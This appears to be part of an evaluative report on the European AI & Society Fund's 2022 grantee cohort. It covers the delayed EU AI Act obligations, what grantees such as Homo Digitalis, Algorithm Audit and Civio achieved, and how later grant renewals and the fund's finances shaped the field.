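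The delay matters more than any of these changes. Obligations for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including policing, migration and welfare, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. Article 27 is also postponed, so no deployer has yet had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the Act. The delay increases the number of exempt systems, because systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

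The main official reason for postponing the high-risk obligations was that the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The right to complain under Article 85 took effect in August 2026 as planned, but people cannot use it to enforce the high-risk obligations until those apply.

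Opinions differ on whether this weakened the Act. Parliament maintains that the law's main provisions remain in place. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, also sees little change but is less pleased about it. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time. The delay is a difficulty for the 2022 cohort because the fund chose many of the 14 grantees to watch over the Act's enforcement, and the rules on high-risk systems will start to apply three years after their grants ended.

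## What the grantees built, and who was funded again

Data protection and freedom of information laws already let campaigners challenge the software that governments use, so most of the 2022 cohort did not have to wait for the AI Act. The cohort's clearest results came through regulators and courts.

### Surveillance in Greece

Homo Digitalis used its grant to hire its first full-time employee, a director for AI and human rights, in 2023. In 2024, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority fined Greece's Ministry of Migration and Asylum €175,000 over two systems in facilities for asylum seekers. Centaurus combines cameras, drones and software that analyses behaviour, while Hyperion checks the fingerprints of people entering and leaving. The authority found that the ministry had not cooperated properly and that its assessments of the risks to people's data were "substantially incomplete". According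 to EDRi, €100,000 of the fine was for failing to make a proper assessment before buying and installing the systems.

The grant cannot have started the case that led to this fine, which the European AI & Society Fund's profile *Homo Digitalis* features prominently. Computer Weekly reports that the authority opened its investigation in March 2022, after a request from Homo Digitalis, two other organisations and a legal academic. That was eight months before the grant, when Homo Digitalis had only volunteers. The profile's other example, a €20 million fine for the facial recognition company Clearview AI, also came before the grant, in July 2022. The volunteers deserve most of the credit for both, though a paid director may have helped to see the ministry case through.

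The same is true of a later success against the police. In 2019 the Greek police ordered 1,000 portable devices that could recognise faces and fingerprints during street checks. Homo Digitalis complained in March 2020. On 31 December 2025, the data protection authority warned the police not to activate the system, because Greek law provided no basis for it. Digital Watch's *Smart policing project halted by Greek data protection authority* explains that the rules the police relied on covered only suspects and detainees. By then the state had paid the full €4 million, three quarters of it from EU funds. Eleftherios Chelioudakis, the executive director of Homo Digitalis, criticises the EU's part in this in *Greece’s AI Smart Policing system ruled unlawful after €4 million public spending*.

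The effect of paid staff is easier to see in how much work the organisation now does. In early 2025, it asked the authority to investigate the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Four months later, the authority found that the company had failed to appoint a representative in the EU. Homo Digitalis' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists 11 studies and membership of six working groups at the European Commission's AI Office. Volunteers still write articles and visit schools, but they have other jobs and could hardly have kept up this much work.

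The Digital Freedom Fund, which finances litigation on digital rights, also paid Homo Digitalis to prepare a challenge to Greek rules on storing communications data, and a Greek foundation supported its school visits. The European AI & Society Fund has given the organisation four grants totalling €346,950. The Fund argues that small, repeated grants made Homo Digitalis credible enough to attract other funders, which is plausible.

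One of the four grants, worth €48,000, paid for a Greek network on AI and human rights. The fund dates the network to 2024, but Homo Digitalis and 33 other organisations held its founding conference in October 2025. Two months later, members met the data protection authority and the National Commission for Human Rights, both of which have a role in protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act.

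### Welfare checks in Rotterdam

Algorithm Audit worked on a problem that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports had already exposed. Rotterdam's system for detecting benefit fraud disproportionately flagged young single mothers who spoke poor Dutch. Some families were falsely accused and temporarily lost their benefits.

The grant paid for two Algorithm Audit case studies in 2023, including one on risk profiling in Rotterdam. Algorithm Audit's commissions include both experts and people affected by the system. It publishes their advice so that other authorities can use it and critics can dispute it.

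The Rotterdam advice sets strict conditions for choosing whose benefits to re-examine. It rules out using certain personal characteristics, and also traits that could reveal them, such as district, literacy level or number of children. Excluding those traits matters because a program can discriminate against an ethnic group without any data on ethnicity. For example, if members of the group mostly live in two districts, the district will identify many of them.

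According to the European AI & Society Fund, the Dutch ministry for digitalisation accepted the guidance, which all 342 municipalities can use but are not obliged to. The fund does not name any municipality that has changed its system as a result. Still, a list of forbidden variables is more useful to a council official buying profiling software than a general warning about bias.

The fund's later support had a more obvious effect on Algorithm Audit itself, which hired more full-time staff and now leads work on a Dutch technical standard. The fund has not said how much other income Algorithm Audit has, so it is hard to know how much the organisation depends on these grants.

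### The source code of BOSCO

Civio won the cohort's most important court case. It had found flaws in BOSCO, Spain's software for electricity subsidies, and asked for the source code, but the government refused to release it. Without the code, outsiders can test some of BOSCO's decisions but cannot check whether it applies the law correctly in every case.

Civio had started this litigation before the grant, so it must have paid for the early stages some other way. The grant supported campaigning around the case and let Civio monitor other public algorithms more consistently. In a 2023 interview with the fund, co-director David Cabo said Civio was ready to go to the Supreme Court.

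In September 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to BOSCO's source code. Civio now plans to use the judgment against other authorities that cite security or intellectual property to keep algorithms secret, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. Civio also wants a national register of algorithms, because people can't request a program's code if they don't know the program exists.

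Civio's win in the BOSCO case is the best result from the 2022 cohort outside the AI Act, because it could affect many other systems and does not rest on a grantee's own estimate of its influence. But Civio might well have won without the fund, because the grant was one of the smallest of the 14 and the case was already under way. The money probably made more difference to Civio's newer work on healthcare, which found hospitals and health services using AI systems that nobody had registered.

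### Networks and subgrants

Danes je nov dan held a regional conference for activists, lawyers and engineers in October 2023. Afterwards, organisations from central Europe and the Western Balkans formed a group to work on AI together. Danes je nov dan was also advising the Slovenian government and compiling a database of AI systems in the country's public sector. The European AI & Society Fund names no campaign or policy change that came from the regional group, which was a few months old at the end of 2023. The group may have been hard to sustain, because the fund does not appear to have renewed Danes je nov dan's grant.

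The European Disability Forum had planned to train its members, but during the grant it found that they had no money to work on AI, so it introduced subgrants. This was sensible, because a national disability organisation has much better access to its own government than a federation in Brussels does. The fund's report for 2023 does not give the number, size or recipients of the subgrants, so their results are unknown.

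Some of the cohort also worked together outside the fund's programmes. In June 2025, Homo Digitalis, SHARE Foundation, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) and four other organisations formed the Pega Coalition to coordinate lawsuits and advocacy against spyware. The fund may have helped them get to know one another, but digital rights groups in Europe already had many other ways to meet.

### Plans that stalled or left little trace

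SHARE and Politiscope had mixed results. The Serbian government withdrew a draft law that would have allowed algorithmic surveillance in public places, and the fund counts this withdrawal among SHARE's main achievements. SHARE had campaigned on the issue for about five years, mostly before the grant, and was soon working on revisions to the legislation. In Croatia, Politiscope proposed requiring debt collection agencies to be open about their use of automated decisions. The authorities accepted some of its suggestions on data protection but rejected those on AI.

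The fund describes what several other grantees produced, but no decisions that changed as a result. Global Health Advocates surveyed French policy on AI in healthcare and wrote a briefing for decision-makers. Eticas enlarged its team and published a guide to adversarial audits, in which outsiders test a system without its owner's help. It also worked on public registers and certification, but the fund does not name an authority that adopted either.

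Systemic Justice, which received the largest grant, had the fewest visible results by the end of 2023. The fund repeated Systemic Justice's plan for lawsuits led by affected communities but named no lawsuit. One year is very little time to build trust with a community and prepare a case, so this does not mean the plan failed. GFF likewise spent the first part of its grant preparing cases under the Digital Services Act. It has since set up a Center for User Rights, which helps other organisations use EU law against large technology companies.

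The fund's accounts also suggest that many grantees were behind schedule. It budgeted €2.59 million for grants in 2023 but paid out €1.80 million, because grantees were late in requesting their instalments. These figures cover all its grantees, and the fund carried the difference forward.

### The 2024 renewals

In 2024, before the 2022 grants had run out, the fund decided which of its policy grantees to keep funding. It had enough money for about two thirds of them. The fund's *What we learned from our renewals process* describes how it scored each organisation on five weighted criteria. Likely future impact and a strategic or unique role counted most, and financial need counted least.

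The fund then looked at the group as a whole. It wanted a range of subjects and countries, and it favoured organisations that its partner foundations would probably not support directly. A good organisation could therefore lose its grant because it was more likely to find funding elsewhere or because another organisation did similar work.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) reports that the fund gave €1.89 million to 18 organisations through its new Build Initiative, which pays for long-term capacity. The fund gave another €370,000 to three organisations for enforcing European law, through its Making Regulation Work programme. Both sets of grants ran until December 2025.

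At least nine of the 2022 cohort won renewals in 2024, and six of those nine won another in January 2026.

| Organisation | 2024 renewal | January 2026 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| SHARE Foundation and Politiscope | €130,141 | None |
| European Disability Forum | €124,500 | €160,000 |
| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | €88,550 | €105,000 |
| EuroMed Rights | €80,500 | None |
| Homo Digitalis | €72,450 | €118,500 |
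| Algorithm Audit | €60,430 | €179,400 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | €59,032 | €80,000 |
| Civio | €40,250 | €77,000 |
| European Council of Autistic People | €30,000 | None |

GFF's 2024 grant came from Making Regulation Work and the other eight from Build. Together the nine received about €686,000.

The fund appears to have published no renewal for Danes je nov dan, Eticas, Fair Trials, Global Health Advocates or Systemic Justice. These five received almost half the money in the 2022 round, including its two largest grants. If they did lose their funding, the fund stopped some of its biggest investments after only two years, which is very little time for litigation or a new certification scheme.

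The fund had offered increases of up to 30%, adjusted for the length of the new grant. Almost everyone asked for the maximum, so the fund had to choose between rejecting more organisations and paying each one less. It settled on a 15% increase. For most of the nine, the award works out at exactly 14 months of the old monthly amount plus 15%. The fund concluded that it should have offered only what it could afford.

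### The January 2026 renewals

In the next, more selective round, the European AI & Society Fund considered proposals from 24 grantees, renewed 14 and ended its support for the other ten. The new grants total about €1.8 million over two years, and eight of the 14 recipients can receive unrestricted money. Six of the 14 came from the 2022 cohort, and their grants come to about €720,000, or 39% of the total. The fund's announcement lists most of these six, and its *Grantee Database* gives the amount for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

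Most of the 2026 awards look larger than those of 2024 because they cover 24 months rather than 14. Only Algorithm Audit got a big annual increase, from about €40,000 under its original grant to almost €90,000. Civio and Homo Digitalis receive somewhat more per year than they did in 2022. The European Disability Forum, GFF and the Ada Lovelace Institute receive less, even before adjusting for inflation.

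Most of the plans for the new grants concern enforcement. Homo Digitalis intends to create Greece's first public register of AI systems used by the authorities, and the European Disability Forum will explain to its members how to use complaints procedures. Algorithm Audit is turning its attention to chatbots that answer citizens' questions on behalf of government.

According to the Network of European Foundations' *State of Play* (2026), the new grants run until the end of December 2027, only weeks after the AI Act's postponed rules for most high-risk uses start to apply. Unless the fund extends the grants, the organisations it paid to prepare for enforcement will lose this funding almost as soon as enforcement begins.

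### A field with few funders

Grantees told the European AI & Society Fund in 2023 that the lack of long-term money was one of their main problems. The fund's own research that year found that the field had too little money and depended heavily on a few funders. Many foundations thought AI was too complicated to support without specialist staff. Those that did take an interest often did so because of one enthusiastic employee, and their support could end if that person changed jobs. The fund has also pointed out that few foundations hold open calls. Most invite organisations to apply, which is a serious obstacle for groups that nobody at the foundation knows.

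Like its grantees, the fund depends on funders that can leave. In 2023 it lost two of its 13 partners. Bertelsmann Stiftung left after a change of strategy, and the Isocrates Foundation stopped making new grants. The fund had budgeted €200,000 from Isocrates for that year, about 11% of expected contributions. Two new partners, the Adessium and MacArthur foundations, more than replaced that amount with a combined €428,000. But the fund could not have prevented either departure, and its grantees would have had even less influence over them.

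The fund has responded mainly by recruiting more foundations. Its *Our impact in 2024* reports more than €5 million in new funding and four new partners that year. By early 2026 the fund had raised €10 million in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Eleven of the 18 partners were already members in 2022. The seven newcomers include the Hewlett Foundation and Postcode Loterij, a Dutch lottery foundation that gave €1 million.

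This makes the fund much less vulnerable to the loss of any one partner, but it is still not a large amount of money. The fund's budget for 2026 is €3.5 million, so €10 million would last just under three years, and some of it has presumably been spent already. The fund awarded €3.5 million in new grants in 2024 and says it distributed €2.4 million in new funding in 2025. According to its *Annual report 2025*, it supported 60 organisations in 27 countries that year, twice the number of policy grantees it had in 2023.

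Having more partners also does not necessarily make the grantees more secure. The fund deliberately favours organisations that its partners would be unlikely to support directly. This is a good use of a pooled fund, but an organisation it drops may have no obvious alternative funder. Homo Digitalis found other donors while the fund still supported it. EUCAP, whose grants were the smallest in both 2022 and 2024, had much less time and money to do the same.
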